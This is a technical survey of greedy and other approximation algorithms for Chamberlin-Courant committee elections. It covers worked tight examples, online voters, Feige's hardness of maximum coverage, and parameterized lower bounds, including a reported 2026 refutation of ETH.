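Xiao and Sikdar (2020), in *Size-Relaxed Committee Selection under the Chamberlin-Courant Rule*, asked how many seats a committee needs to fully match the satisfaction of the best k-member committee. They were concerned that if an approximation algorithm fills a fixed number of seats, a losing candidate might find a committee with higher satisfaction than the one announced and demand that it take office. Many organizers can add seats more easily than settle such a dispute. For example, a library can subscribe to a few more journals, and a company can add products to its range.

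With whole-number scores, the gap is also a whole number, so it is zero once it falls below 1. With approval ballots, OPT is at most n, so k ln n rounds, rounded up, are enough. Under Borda scores, OPT is at most n(m − 1), so k ln(n(m − 1)) rounds, rounded up, are enough. If m is at most some fixed power of n, as Xiao and Sikdar assume, both bounds are at most a constant times k log n.

We can get a slightly better bound by splitting the run in two. After k ln(OPT/k) rounds the gap is at most k, and each later round reduces it by at least one point until it closes, so k more rounds suffice. With 1,000 approval voters and k = 10, this lowers the bound from 70 seats to 57. With 1,000 Borda voters and 100 candidates, even the better bound is more than 100 seats, so it is useless.

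For other scores, Xiao and Sikdar run greedy for k(log(mnγ) + 1) rounds, where γ is the largest difference in points between neighbouring ballot positions divided by the smallest. After k log(mnγ) rounds, the gap is no larger than the smallest difference, so one further improvement closes it. The committee again has k · O(log n) members if γ is at most a fixed power of n.

Without that condition, greedy can need far more seats. In an example from Xiao and Sikdar, position n is worth 1 point, the next position up is worth 1/n more, the one above that a further 1/n², and so on, while positions below n are worth nothing. Two candidates together give every voter a representative in position n/2. Greedy instead starts with a candidate whom every voter ranks n-th, then takes one whom all but one voter rank a place higher, and continues in this way. After n/4 rounds it still has not exactly matched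 the pair's total satisfaction, but the shortfall is tiny, so greedy is still an extremely good approximation.

For Borda and many other scoring functions, Xiao and Sikdar also proved that no efficient algorithm can achieve a factor that grows more slowly than log n, unless P = NP. They start from the dominating set problem, which asks for the smallest set of vertices in a graph such that every other vertex is adjacent to one in the set. Each vertex becomes a voter and a large group of candidates, one of whom is the group's delegate. Voters rank the delegates of their own vertex and its neighbours first, then the other candidates from those groups, and then everyone else.

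If k vertices dominate the graph, their delegates give every voter a representative in the top n positions. If a committee has no member from a voter's own group or a neighbouring one, that voter's representative ranks so low that this one loss exceeds the total loss of n voters whose representatives are all at position n. A committee of any size that avoids such a loss therefore gives a dominating set with no more vertices than the committee has members. A better size guarantee for committees would give a better one for dominating sets, which is impossible unless P = NP.

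A committee that matches the best committee of k on satisfaction also matches it on dissatisfaction, so these results, unlike the 63% ratio, apply to both measures. *An improved approximation algorithm for k-Median* (Young, 2025) works with dissatisfaction directly and allows it to take arbitrary values. Its algorithm finds a committee with fewer than (1 + 2 ln(n/k)) · k members whose total dissatisfaction is no higher than that of any committee of k. This bound does not depend on how unequal the scores are, so it covers cases like the example above, for which Xiao and Sikdar had no good guarantee.

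### Fewer or less accurate marginal gains

Submodularity also reduces computation. A candidate's gain never rises from one round to the next, so a gain computed in an earlier round is an upper bound on the current one. The lazy greedy method, which Alexanderian describes, sorts the candidates by their last known gains and recomputes only the gain of the candidate at the top. If that candidate stays on top, the method elects them, because no other candidate can have a larger gain. Otherwise it re-sorts the list and tries again. Apart from ties, this elects the same committee as the ordinary algorithm, often after computing far fewer gains.

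Stochastic greedy saves more computation by giving up a little satisfaction. In each round it draws (m/k) ln(1/ε) candidates at random, rounded up, and elects the best of them. On average it reaches at least 1 − 1/e − ε of the optimum. With 6,000 candidates, 460 seats and ε = 0.01, each round considers 61 candidates, for a total of about 28,000 computations instead of 2.65 million. This sample is large enough because it would miss all k members of the optimal committee with probability at most ε. As greedy elects some of these members, the chance of drawing one of the others falls, but fewer members then account for the whole gap to the optimum.

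In some problems even one round is hard. If a city is choosing bus routes, the candidates are all the possible routes through its streets, and finding the route with the largest gain may itself be NP-hard. Goundan and Schulz analyzed what happens when each round finds a candidate whose gain is at least 1/α of the largest, for some α ≥ 1. Only line 4 of the proof changes. Each round now closes at least 1/(αk) of the gap, and after k rounds the committee reaches at least

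1 − (1 − 1/(αk))ᵏ ≥ 1 − e^(−1/α)

of the optimum. If every choice comes within a factor of 1.1 of the best gain, the guarantee falls from 63% to about 60%. If α = 2, it is 39%, the same as for an exact run that stops halfway.

The greedy algorithm also tolerates estimated gains that are each wrong by at most δ points. The candidate with the largest estimated gain then has a true gain at most 2δ below the largest true gain, so each round may close up to 2δ less of the gap than it would with exact gains. Later rounds recover part of this loss, and the total loss over k rounds is at most 2kδ. Reliable estimates of the gains are therefore enough, and a sample of the voters can provide them.

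### Voters who arrive one at a time

Oren and Lucier (2014), in *Online (Budgeted) Social Choice*, studied how to elect candidates before seeing all the ballots. Their example is a manufacturer that opens new production lines as customers arrive. Each customer ranks all the possible products, the manufacturer may then add products to its range, and the customer takes their favorite from the range. The range can hold at most k products, and additions are permanent. Oren and Lucier compare the customers' total satisfaction with what the best k products in hindsight would have given.

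If voters can arrive in any order, no algorithm has a constant approximation ratio. Even with one seat and voters who each care about a single candidate, the ratio is at most O(log log m / log m), which tends to 0 as the number of candidates m grows. This also holds for randomized algorithms, provided the order of arrival does not depend on their random choices.

To prove this, Oren and Lucier let voters arrive in blocks. First nX/m voters want candidate 1, then nX²/m want candidate 2, and so on, with each block X times the size of the one before. At some point the growth stops, and the remaining voters spread evenly over all the candidates. The best choice is the candidate of the last large block, and any other candidate scores only about 1/X as much. But while that block is arriving, the algorithm cannot determine whether a larger one will follow. If there can be up to L blocks, there must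 be one during which the algorithm elects someone with probability at most 1/L, and the growth may stop at that block. The expected ratio is then on the order of 1/L + 1/X, and setting both L and X to log m / log log m gives the result. The bound holds even with unlimited computing power, because the algorithm lacks information about later voters.

If the same voters arrive in random order, the early ones are a fair sample of the rest. Oren and Lucier use the following procedure.

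1. Watch the first t = n^(2/3) · (log n + k log m) voters without electing anyone.
2. Run the greedy algorithm on their ballots.
3. Elect the resulting committee and keep it for everyone who arrives later.

If m is smaller than n^(1/3 − ε) for some fixed ε > 0, the expected satisfaction is at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ − o(1) times the optimum, where the o(1) term vanishes as n grows. Apart from that term, this is the ratio greedy guarantees when it has all the ballots from the start.

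The main step is to show that the sample is accurate for every committee at once. If scores are scaled so that a first choice is worth 1, a standard bound on random samples implies that any given committee's average satisfaction in the sample is very unlikely to differ from its true average by more than n^(−1/3). There are roughly mᵏ possible committees, and the term k log m makes the sample large enough to cover all of them. With probability at least 1 − 2/n, every committee's sample average is within n^(−1/3) of its true average.

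The total loss from sampling error is then on the order of n^(2/3) points, and the t voters in the sample, who get nothing, add at most t to the loss. The k candidates with the most first places are the favourites of at least kn/m voters, so OPT ≥ kn/m, and both losses become negligible relative to OPT as n grows.

This can require a very large electorate. With a million voters, ten candidates and three seats, the sample contains about 207,000 people, so about a fifth of the electorate is unserved. With a billion voters, the unserved share is under 3%.

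Greedy is needed here only for speed. The procedure works with any algorithm in step 2 and preserves that algorithm's approximation ratio, apart from the vanishing term. With unlimited computing time, the organizer could find the best committee for the sample and come arbitrarily close to the true optimum. Greedy already does this when the committee has only one seat.

Oren and Lucier also consider an organizer who can remove a candidate at a fixed cost ρ, which makes an unfavorable order of arrival much less harmful. For one seat, they divide the voters into successive periods and draw a candidate at random for each period, favoring those who would have scored well so far. After subtracting the removal costs, total satisfaction is at most (32n²ρ ln m)^(1/3) below that of the best single candidate. For fixed m and ρ, the shortfall per voter approaches zero as n grows.

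With k seats, the same method has to keep a weight for every possible committee, which is too slow unless k is very small. Oren and Lucier give an efficient version for voters who each award points to at most d candidates. It maximizes the sum of the committee members' scores divided by d. For each voter, this quantity is between 1/d of their true satisfaction and the full amount. For large n, this version reaches nearly 1/d of the optimum.

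## Elections on which greedy does no better than its guarantee

Calling the 1 − 1/e guarantee tight can mean two things. One is that in some elections greedy reaches only 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the optimum, so no better proof could raise the guarantee. The other is that no efficient algorithm has a better ratio unless P = NP, which is how Barman, Fawzi and Fermé (2020) use the word in *Tight Approximation Guarantees for Concave Coverage Problems*. A few approval elections are enough to prove the first claim, but they leave open whether another algorithm could do better.

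### Two seats and four voters

Call the candidates o₁, o₂, g₁ and g₂, with o for optimal and g for greedy. The four voters approve the following candidates.

| Voter | Approves |
|---|---|
| 1 | o₁, g₁ |
| 2 | o₁, g₂ |
| 3 | o₂, g₁ |
| 4 | o₂ |

The committee {o₁, o₂} satisfies all four voters. In the first round o₁, o₂ and g₁ have two supporters each. Suppose greedy breaks the tie in favor of g₁. Voters 2 and 4 then have no representative, and o₁, o₂ and g₂ would each add one of them. If greedy then elects g₂, its committee satisfies three of the four voters, which is exactly the 3/4 of the optimum that the theorem guarantees for k = 2.

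The second tie does not affect the result, because every choice leads to a total of 3. Greedy falls short because it elects g₁, who represents one supporter of o₁ and one of o₂. It would then need both o₁ and o₂ to represent the remaining voters, but it has only one seat left.

### Three seats and 27 voters

In this example, 27 voters form three blocks of nine, each arranged in a 3 × 3 square. Everyone in a block approves that block's own candidate, o₁, o₂ or o₃, so these three together satisfy everyone. The voters in the top row of every square also approve g₁, and those in the left column also approve g₂. Each of the five candidates has nine supporters.

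If greedy elects g₁ first, each block has six voters left. Three of g₂'s nine supporters already have a representative, so g₂ would add six newly represented voters, as would each o-candidate. If greedy elects g₂, four voters remain in each block. Let g₃ be a candidate whom four of these twelve voters approve.

| Round | Voters left in each block | Gain of each o-candidate | Greedy elects | Gain | Voters left in total |
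|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | g₁ | 9 | 18 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | g₂ | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | g₃ | 4 | 8 |

Greedy satisfies 19 of the 27 voters, or 70.4%, which is 1 − (2/3)³.

When the g-candidates are replaced one at a time, most of the best committee's advantage appears only at the last step. Replacing g₃ with o₁ leaves the total at 19, replacing g₂ with o₂ raises it to 21, and replacing g₁ with o₃ raises it to 27.

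### Any number of seats

*On the Average-Case Performance of Greedy for Maximum Coverage* (Balkanski, Chatzitheodorou and Sentenac, 2026) attributes the general construction to *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function* (Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1978). The construction has kᵏ voters, each with a different code of k digits, where every digit is a number from 1 to k.

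- The supporters of gᵢ, for i from 1 to k − 1, are the voters whose i-th digit is 1.
- The supporters of oⱼ, for j from 1 to k, are the voters whose last digit is j.

For k = 3, the last digit gives the block, and the other two give the row and column. The construction has no candidate gₖ, because any o-candidate adds as much in the last round as gₖ would.

Suppose greedy has elected only g-candidates so far. The voters without a representative are those with no 1 in the corresponding digits. Their other digits take every value equally often, so each remaining candidate has the support of exactly 1/k of them. The remaining candidates are therefore tied, and greedy may elect another g-candidate. Once it has elected k − 1 g-candidates and one o-candidate, (k − 1)ᵏ of the kᵏ voters have no representative, so greedy reaches exactly 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the optimum.

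All four lines of the guarantee's proof hold with equality here, where O is the committee of o-candidates and S is the committee before any given round.

1. **Monotonicity:** O already satisfies every voter, so f(S ∪ O) equals OPT.
2. **Arithmetic:** this line is an equality in every election.
3. **Submodularity:** no voter approves two o-candidates, so each of them adds as much after the others have joined S as before.
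4. **The greedy choice:** every o-candidate ties with the candidate greedy elects, so each adds the full amount g.

Each round therefore closes exactly 1/k of the remaining gap to the optimal score. The proof is loose only in its final estimate, (1 − 1/k)ᵏ ≤ 1/e, whose two sides converge as k grows. Greedy always achieves more than a 1 − 1/e fraction of the optimal score, but for any larger constant, it falls short on some election once k is large enough.

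Torrico, Singh and Pokutta (2020), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Greedy Algorithm*, also count the voters that mixed committees leave without a representative in this election. A committee with ℓ g-candidates and k − ℓ o-candidates, where ℓ is at most k − 1, leaves ℓ(k − 1)^ℓ · k^(k−ℓ−1) such voters. For k = 3, this gives 8, 6 and 0 voters for ℓ = 2, 1 and 0, as in the replacements above.

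The election has 2k − 1 candidates, so any two committees share at least one member. The greedy committee shares exactly one member with the best committee, yet greedy does no better than its guarantee. The better guarantees that Laitila and Moilanen proved for overlapping solutions can therefore apply only when the two committees share at least two members.

With approval ballots, greedy can meet the bound exactly only if there are at least kᵏ voters. Greedy's total is a whole number, and the fraction (kᵏ − (k − 1)ᵏ)/kᵏ is in lowest terms because k and k − 1 have no common factor, so the optimum must be a multiple of kᵏ. For ten seats, that means at least ten billion voters, though far fewer are enough to come close to the bound.

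### Whether bad tie-breaking is to blame

Greedy would find the best committee in all these elections if it broke every tie in favor of an o-candidate. It may therefore seem that a better tie-breaking rule would improve the guarantee.

An election on which greedy exactly meets the bound must have ties. If even one member of the best committee would add less than greedy's choice, line 4 of the proof becomes a strict inequality, and the round closes more than 1/k of the gap. But a small change to the ballots removes the ties that matter and hardly changes the ratio.

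Suppose we replace each voter in the two-seat election with 25 identical copies and add one voter who approves only g₁. Then g₁ has 51 supporters and o₁ and o₂ have 50 each, so greedy must elect g₁ first. Every other candidate then adds 25 voters, so greedy satisfies 76 voters, while {o₁, o₂} satisfies 100. The extra voter raises the ratio from 75% to 76%, and using more copies brings it as close to 75% as we like.

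The same change works for every k. Make N copies of each voter in the general construction, and add k − 1 voters, each of whom approves a different g-candidate and no one else. Every o-candidate is now one vote behind the remaining g-candidates until greedy has elected all of these. The best committee satisfies Nkᵏ voters, and greedy's ratio is

1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ + (k − 1)/(Nkᵏ).

For five seats, copying is hardly necessary, because even with N = 1, adding four voters to the original 3,125 raises the ratio by only 0.0013. *Accelerated Relax-and-Round for Concave Coverage Problems* (2026) uses a similar device for a problem in which voters can benefit from several members. In the first phase of its construction, each set that greedy is meant to pick covers one more element than each set in the optimal solution.

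Schoenebeck, Tao and Yu (2020), in *Limitations of Greed*, avoid ties in a different way. They study viral marketing, where a company gives its product to k people and hopes their recommendations reach as many others as possible. In their example for networks with one-way links, the people greedy picks reach separate groups, each about 1 − 1/k times the size of the one before. Each person in the best selection reaches about 1/k of every group. The groups are just large enough that greedy always picks a person who reaches one whole group over anyone in the best selection.

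Greedy also does badly on elections of ordinary size that follow this pattern. One such election has ten seats and 1,000 voters in ten blocks of 100, and each block approves its own o-candidate. There are also nine g-candidates, with 101, 91, 82, 74, 67, 60, 54, 49 and 44 supporters. No two g-candidates share a supporter, and each one's supporters are spread as evenly as possible over the blocks.

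In the first round, g₁ beats every o-candidate by 101 voters to 100. No block then has more than 90 unsatisfied voters, so g₂ wins the next seat with 91, and the remaining g-candidates follow in order. An o-candidate wins the last seat and adds 38 voters. Greedy satisfies 660 voters in total, while the ten o-candidates would satisfy all 1,000. Greedy therefore reaches 66.0% of the optimum under any tie-breaking rule, just above the 65.1% guaranteed for ten seats.

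### What the bad elections have in common

The equalities in the proof also show what an approval election must look like for greedy to end exactly at the bound. The members of the best committee have equally many supporters and none in common. Until the last round, greedy elects only candidates whose supporters all approve someone on the best committee. Each of these candidates is approved by exactly 1/k of each optimal member's remaining supporters, meaning those who approve no one elected so far. If the fraction differed between optimal members, some optimal member would have more than the average number of supporters left, and greedy would close more than 1/k of the gap in the next round.

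The electorate consists of k equally large parties. The best committee has one member from each, but greedy elects candidates with moderate support in every party. Each of them, when elected, gives a representative to at least as many unrepresented voters as any party's own candidate would. Together they leave the same proportion of every party without a representative.

Any election where greedy does only slightly better than its guarantee must nearly match this pattern. Schoenebeck and colleagues' results on maximum coverage show how much each departure from the pattern improves greedy's performance when there are at least two seats. Here ε is any positive number.

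| Departure from the pattern | Greedy's ratio exceeds 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ by at least |
|---|---|
| The first member greedy elects belongs to the best committee | 1/(4k²) |
| The first member's share of the voters whom the best committee satisfies differs from 1/k by more than ε | ε/4 |
| The first member has more than ε · OPT supporters who approve no one on the best committee | ε/16 |
| The best committee's members have more than (1 + ε) · OPT supporters in total, counting shared supporters repeatedly | ε/(8k) |
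| Some member of the best committee has fewer than (1/k − ε) · OPT supporters | ε/(8k) |

Random ballots rarely produce such a precise arrangement. Balkanski and colleagues analyzed elections with n voters and n candidates, where each candidate has d supporters drawn at random. They gave every candidate the same number of supporters because this seems to be hard for greedy, and greedy did worst in this case in their simulations.

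Even so, the ratio of greedy's expected satisfaction to the expected optimum exceeds 1 − 1/e by at least a fixed constant for all n, d and k. In large elections, the ratio is close to 1 if d is large or if k is far from n/d, the committee size at which the members' supporter counts add up to the size of the electorate. When d = 2 and k is a suitable multiple of n, the ratio is at most 0.94. These results are for a particular random model, which leaves out patterns found in real voters' approvals.

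### One good choice at the start

In the worst-case elections, greedy finds the best committee if it starts with o₁ already elected. The g-candidates then each lose about 1/k of their supporters, while o₂ loses none, so greedy elects the other o-candidates.

Nobody knows in advance which candidate to start with, but it is possible to try them all. Nemhauser and Wolsey studied a family of algorithms that run greedy from every possible set of q starting members and keep the best result. One of these sets consists of q members of the best committee who together achieve at least q/k of OPT. The other k − q members of the best committee could close the remaining gap, and greedy has k − q rounds left. The usual argument then gives a ratio of at least

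1 − ((k − q)/k) · (1 − 1/(k − q))^(k−q).

With three seats and one starting member, the guarantee rises from 19/27 (70.4%) to 5/6 (83.3%). With ten seats, it rises from 65.1% to 68.8% for one starting member and to 72.5% for two. If there are 100 candidates, trying every single starting member takes 100 runs of greedy, and trying every pair takes 4,950.

For a fixed number of seats, a slower but still polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better ratio than greedy. For any fixed q, however, this advantage disappears as k grows, and the guarantee approaches 1 − 1/e.

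### Restrictions that rule out the bad elections

The construction requires ballots on which each g-candidate shares supporters with every optimal member and has no other supporters. Some problems do not allow this. Schoenebeck and colleagues show that in a standard model of viral marketing with two-way links, greedy's ratio exceeds 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ by at least a constant times 1/k³. This is because a person who reaches much of the best selection's audience also reaches some people whom that selection misses. The guaranteed improvement is still small for large k, since in some networks the improvement is at most a constant times 1/k^0.2.

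Borda ballots are far more restrictive, and when k is large they rule out elections anywhere near this bad.

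## Why no efficient algorithm does better with approval ballots

Unless P = NP, every efficient algorithm for approval ballots reaches only about 63% of the optimum in some elections. The proof comes from research on maximum coverage. These elections can differ from one algorithm to another, and a slightly different algorithm would find the best committee in the ones where greedy drops to about 63%.

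### Approval elections are coverage problems

An approval election is a maximum coverage problem in which the voters are the elements and each candidate is the set of voters who approve that candidate. Conversely, any maximum coverage problem can be written as an approval election with one candidate for each set and one voter for each element. Each voter approves exactly the candidates whose sets contain that voter's element.

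The number of elements that k sets cover equals the number of voters that the corresponding committee satisfies. An algorithm for one problem therefore achieves the same approximation ratio for the other, and any limit on the ratio applies to both. This correspondence works because an approval ballot, unlike a Borda ballot, lets a voter choose any combination of candidates.

### Feige's theorem

In 1998 Uriel Feige proved that no polynomial-time algorithm for maximum coverage has a ratio of 1 − 1/e + ε, for any constant ε > 0, unless P = NP. He showed that it is NP-hard to tell apart two kinds of election:

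- Some k candidates have equally many supporters, no two of them share a supporter, and together they satisfy every voter.
- Every committee of k satisfies at most a fraction 1 − 1/e + ε of the voters.

An algorithm with a ratio better than 1 − 1/e could distinguish elections where some committee satisfies every voter from elections where no committee satisfies more than about 1 − 1/e (63%) of voters. It would satisfy more than this fraction in every election of the first kind, which is impossible in the second. So even if we know in advance that some committee satisfies everyone, no efficient algorithm can always find a committee that satisfies 64% of voters, unless P = NP.

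If k candidates each have a random 1/k of the electorate as supporters, a voter has no representative with probability (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which is close to 1/e when k is large. So we would expect the k candidates to satisfy about 1 − 1/e of voters. In the second kind of election, the supporters of any k candidates overlap at least about as much as random groups would. The limit could not be lower, because greedy satisfies at least 63.2% of voters whenever some committee satisfies them all. If no committee in the second kind of election could satisfy more than 60%, running greedy would distinguish the two kinds.

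### How the hard elections work

Feige's proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Each clause involves three variables, as in "x or y or not z". By the PCP theorem, it is NP-hard even to distinguish formulas that can be fully satisfied from formulas where every assignment violates at least some fixed fraction of the clauses.

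We can express this as a problem of choosing consistent answers. Each clause has seven possible answers, the assignments to its three variables that make it true, and each variable has two, true and false. An answer for a clause implies an answer for each of its variables, and the goal is to choose answers that agree as often as possible. Manurangsi (2019), in *Tight Running Time Lower Bounds for Strong Inapproximability of Maximum k-Coverage*, calls the general form of this problem Label Cover. Parallel repetition, which groups clauses and variables into larger bundles, widens the gap. It is then NP-hard to tell whether all the answers can agree or at most a small fraction can, however small we choose that fraction.

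A simplified version of Feige's construction turns this into an election. Each candidate pairs a bundle of clauses with one possible answer. There are as many seats as bundles, so a committee can include one answer for each bundle. The ballots are designed so that a committee satisfies all the voters only if its answers agree.

Suppose a variable x appears in clauses 1 and 2. We create four voters with the codes 11, 12, 21 and 22. The first digit corresponds to the answer "true" and the second to "false". If a candidate's answer for clause 1 makes x true, the voters whose first digit is 1 approve that candidate. If a candidate's answer is for clause 2, the voters who approve it are those with a 2 in the position for the value it gives x.

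| Voter's code | Clause 1, x true | Clause 2, x true | Clause 2, x false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | approves | | |
| 12 | approves | | approves |
| 21 | | approves | |
| 22 | | approves | approves |

If two candidates both make x true, together they satisfy all four voters, with no overlap. If one makes x true and the other makes it false, both satisfy voter 12 and neither satisfies voter 21, so together they satisfy only three of the four voters.

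The full construction makes a block of voters like this for each bundle of variables and each list of D clause bundles connected to it. A voter's code has one digit, from 1 to D, for every possible answer to the variable bundle. Voters approve a candidate for the j-th clause bundle on the list if their digit for the answer that candidate implies is j. If the D elected candidates all imply the same answer, they split the block evenly. If they all imply different answers, their supporters depend on different digits, which vary independently, so they satisfy a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/D)ᴰ of the block, which approaches 1 − 1/e as D grows.

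Electing several candidates for one bundle and none for another does not help. The average number of elected candidates relevant to a block is still D. If *a* elected candidates relevant to a block all imply different answers, they leave a fraction (1 − 1/D)ᵃ of the block unsatisfied, and the average of this fraction over all blocks is smallest when *a* is the same for every block.

A committee that satisfies noticeably more than 1 − 1/e of the voters must therefore include candidates for different clause bundles who imply the same answer in many of the blocks. If we then pick one elected answer at random for each clause bundle, the answers agree fairly often. We can choose the bundles so that such frequent agreement is impossible unless the original formula is satisfiable, which proves the theorem.

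### When every voter approves exactly t candidates

Feige's theorem also applies to t-approval, although the voters in his elections may approve different numbers of candidates. We can extend every ballot to the same length t, where t is at least the length of the longest ballot. For each voter who approves only a < t candidates, we add t − a dummy candidates whom only this voter approves. This adds at most nt dummies, so the election is still of polynomial size.

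Once we remove voters who approve no real candidate, the dummies cannot improve the best committee. Each dummy satisfies a single voter, so we can replace it with a real candidate whom that voter approves without reducing the number of satisfied voters. If that candidate already has a seat, the voter is satisfied without the dummy, and any other real candidate can replace it. An algorithm with a better ratio for t-approval would therefore give a better ratio for all approval elections.

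The drawback is a very long list of candidates. If t is twice the length of the longest original ballot, every voter gets at least t/2 dummies, so there are at least nt/2 candidates and each voter approves at most a fraction 2/n of them.

If t is instead a fixed share of m, the problem becomes much easier. Suppose every voter approves 10% of the candidates. In each round, some candidate must then be approved by at least 10% of the voters who still lack a representative. Greedy therefore leaves at most 0.9ᵏ of all voters without a representative after filling k seats. It represents at least 65% of voters with 10 seats, 87% with 20 and 95% with 30.

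When each voter approves t of the m candidates and the share t/m is fixed, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves ratio 1 − ε for any ε > 0. If k is large enough, greedy satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of all voters. Otherwise k is below a constant that depends only on t/m and ε, so exhaustive search takes polynomial time. With a limit of 30 seats, that search would be far too slow in practice, but because the algorithm runs in polynomial time, Feige's theorem cannot extend to these elections unless P = NP. Hard t-approval elections must therefore have ballots that are short relative to the list of candidates.

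### Algorithms that only see committee totals

Nemhauser and Wolsey proved a limit twenty years before Feige's result, and theirs does not depend on P ≠ NP. It applies to algorithms that can look up the value f(S) of any committee S but have no other information about f. The greedy algorithm is one of these, since it only needs to compare totals.

Running greedy from every set of q starting members takes on the order of mᑫ⁺¹ evaluations of f when k is fixed. Nemhauser and Wolsey proved that no algorithm that uses this many evaluations has a better ratio for monotone submodular functions in general. For any fixed q, the ratio tends to 1 − 1/e as k grows, so no number of evaluations that is a fixed power of m is enough to guarantee a ratio of 1 − 1/e + ε for every k.

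A larger version of greedy's worst-case elections shows why totals can reveal so little. Let o₁, …, oₖ divide the electorate into k equal parts, and let every other candidate have the support of exactly 1/k of the voters, independently of all the others. A committee with a of the o-candidates and b others then satisfies a fraction

1 − (1 − a/k)(1 − 1/k)ᵇ

of the voters. If a is 0 or 1, this equals 1 − (1 − 1/k)^(a+b), which depends only on the size of the committee. An algorithm that asks about committees of at most k members therefore learns nothing about who the o-candidates are until it happens to ask about two of them together.

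Suppose there are three seats and 10,000 candidates, with the three o-candidates hidden at random among them. The chance that a given committee of three contains at least two of them is less than 1 in 5 million, so after a million questions the algorithm has found such a committee with probability at most 18%. If it hasn't, the best committee it has checked satisfies 19/27 of the voters, or 70.4%, while {o₁, o₂, o₃} satisfies everyone. Greedy reaches the same 70.4% with about 30,000 questions.

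This argument does not limit algorithms that can read the ballots, because they would find that o₁, o₂ and o₃ have no supporters in common. The example also needs 3⁹⁹⁹⁸ voters, a number with more than 4,700 digits, to make the supporter groups exactly independent. Feige's theorem covers algorithms that read every ballot, in elections of manageable size, but it assumes that P ≠ NP.

### Spending more time on small committees

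Exhaustive search is exact but takes on the order of mᵏ steps. A more useful compromise would be a fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) algorithm, which takes f(k) · N^c steps, where N is the size of the election, c is a constant and f is any function, even a rapidly growing one. Feige's theorem does not rule out an FPT algorithm with a better ratio, because its hard elections have many seats.

Until October 2026, there was good reason to think that no efficient algorithm could improve on the 1 − 1/e guarantee with approval ballots. The evidence relied on two assumptions about 3-SAT. The first, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), was that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(o(n)) steps, where o(n) means any quantity that grows more slowly than n. The second, Gap-ETH, was the stronger assumption that no algorithm can distinguish, in that many steps, satisfiable formulas from formulas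 where every assignment violates at least some fixed fraction of the clauses.

Cohen-Addad, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Tight FPT Approximations for k-Median and k-Means*, proved that under Gap-ETH no FPT algorithm for maximum coverage has a ratio above 1 − 1/e. They divided a formula's clauses into a small number ℓ of large bundles. Each bundle has 2^(n/ℓ) possible answers, up to a constant factor in the exponent, so the election has very many candidates but few seats. An algorithm with a ratio above 1 − 1/e whose running time grew slowly enough with the number of candidates would solve the gap version of 3-SAT in 2^(o(n)) steps.

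The earlier proof also needed parallel repetition to widen the gap, and r rounds of it increase the number of seats from ℓ to ℓʳ. As a result, its lower bound on the running time was only N raised to a small power of k. Manurangsi replaced the repetition with a more efficient argument and showed that, under Gap-ETH, no algorithm achieves 1 − 1/e + ε in T(k) · N^(o(k)) steps, for any function T. If Gap-ETH holds, exhaustive search is therefore the fastest way to beat greedy's ratio, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

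Guruswami, Lin and colleagues (2024) obtained similar results from ETH alone in *Almost Optimal Time Lower Bound for Approximating Parameterized Clique, CSP, and More*. They showed that for a ratio of 1 − 1/e + ε, the exponent of the number of candidates in the running time must be at least k^ε′, where ε′ is a positive constant that depends on ε. For some unspecified constant ratio below 1, the exponent must be nearly k.

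ETH is false. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* reports that OpenAI announced a refutation by one of its models on 26 October 2026. The next day, Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a deterministic algorithm found by an internal Claude model, with a proof formalized in the proof checker Lean. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation. Gap-ETH is also false, because an algorithm that solves 3-SAT exactly also solves its gap version.

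The theorems that assume ETH or Gap-ETH are still correct, but they no longer rule anything out. The refutation does not provide a better algorithm for coverage. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Feige's theorem is unaffected because it assumes only that P ≠ NP, and refuting ETH does not establish that P = NP (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*).

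### What is known without ETH

Some evidence against better FPT algorithms relies on the assumption that FPT ≠ W[1] instead of ETH. The class W[1] contains problems that researchers believe have no FPT algorithms. Karthik, Lee and Manurangsi (2024), in *On Equivalence of Parameterized Inapproximability of k-Median, k-Max-Coverage, and 2-CSP*, showed that guaranteeing a ratio of 1 − 1/ρ(k) is W[1]-hard for every computable function ρ that grows without limit, however slowly. For example, unless FPT = W[1], no FPT algorithm guarantees a ratio of 1 − 1/log k for large k. The result leaves open whether an FPT algorithm could guarantee a constant ratio such as 70% or even 99%.

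For constant ratios, the hardness result depends on the parameterized inapproximability hypothesis (PIH), which concerns problems with k variables, each with many possible values, and constraints on pairs of variables. PIH is the conjecture that it is W[1]-hard to distinguish problems where all constraints can be met from problems where every assignment violates at least some fixed fraction of them. Cohen-Addad and colleagues' construction shows that if PIH is true, achieving any constant ratio above 1 − 1/e for maximum coverage is W[1]-hard.

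Karthik and colleagues proved conversely that if any constant ratio below 1 is W[1]-hard for coverage, then PIH holds (with randomized reductions). For fixed k, they first sample a number of voters proportional to log m, which roughly preserves the differences between good and bad committees. They then divide these voters into small groups. One variable for each seat records who fills it, and one for each group records which of its voters each committee member satisfies. The constraints check that these records are consistent. The groups are small enough that the number of possible records is polynomial in m.

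Together, the two directions imply that if an FPT algorithm always reached 64% of the optimum, slightly more than greedy guarantees, then a randomized FPT algorithm could estimate the optimum to within 1%, or any other constant percentage. Guruswami and several co-authors had earlier shown that the gap problem in PIH has no FPT algorithm if ETH holds, but that result no longer supports PIH.

### Covering everyone with more seats

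Two results from September 2026 concern a different problem, finding the smallest committee that satisfies every voter, which is the set cover problem. Guruswami and Ren (2026), in *Almost Optimal FPT Inapproximability for k-SetCover*, used a proof discovered by GPT-6 Astra to show that, unless FPT = W[1], no FPT algorithm can approximate the size of this committee within a factor of log m / log log m. Lin and Zheng (2026), in *Near-Logarithmic Inapproximability of Parameterized Set Cover*, independently proved a similar bound for any fixed k. Greedy achieves a factor on the order of log n, so there is little room for improvement.

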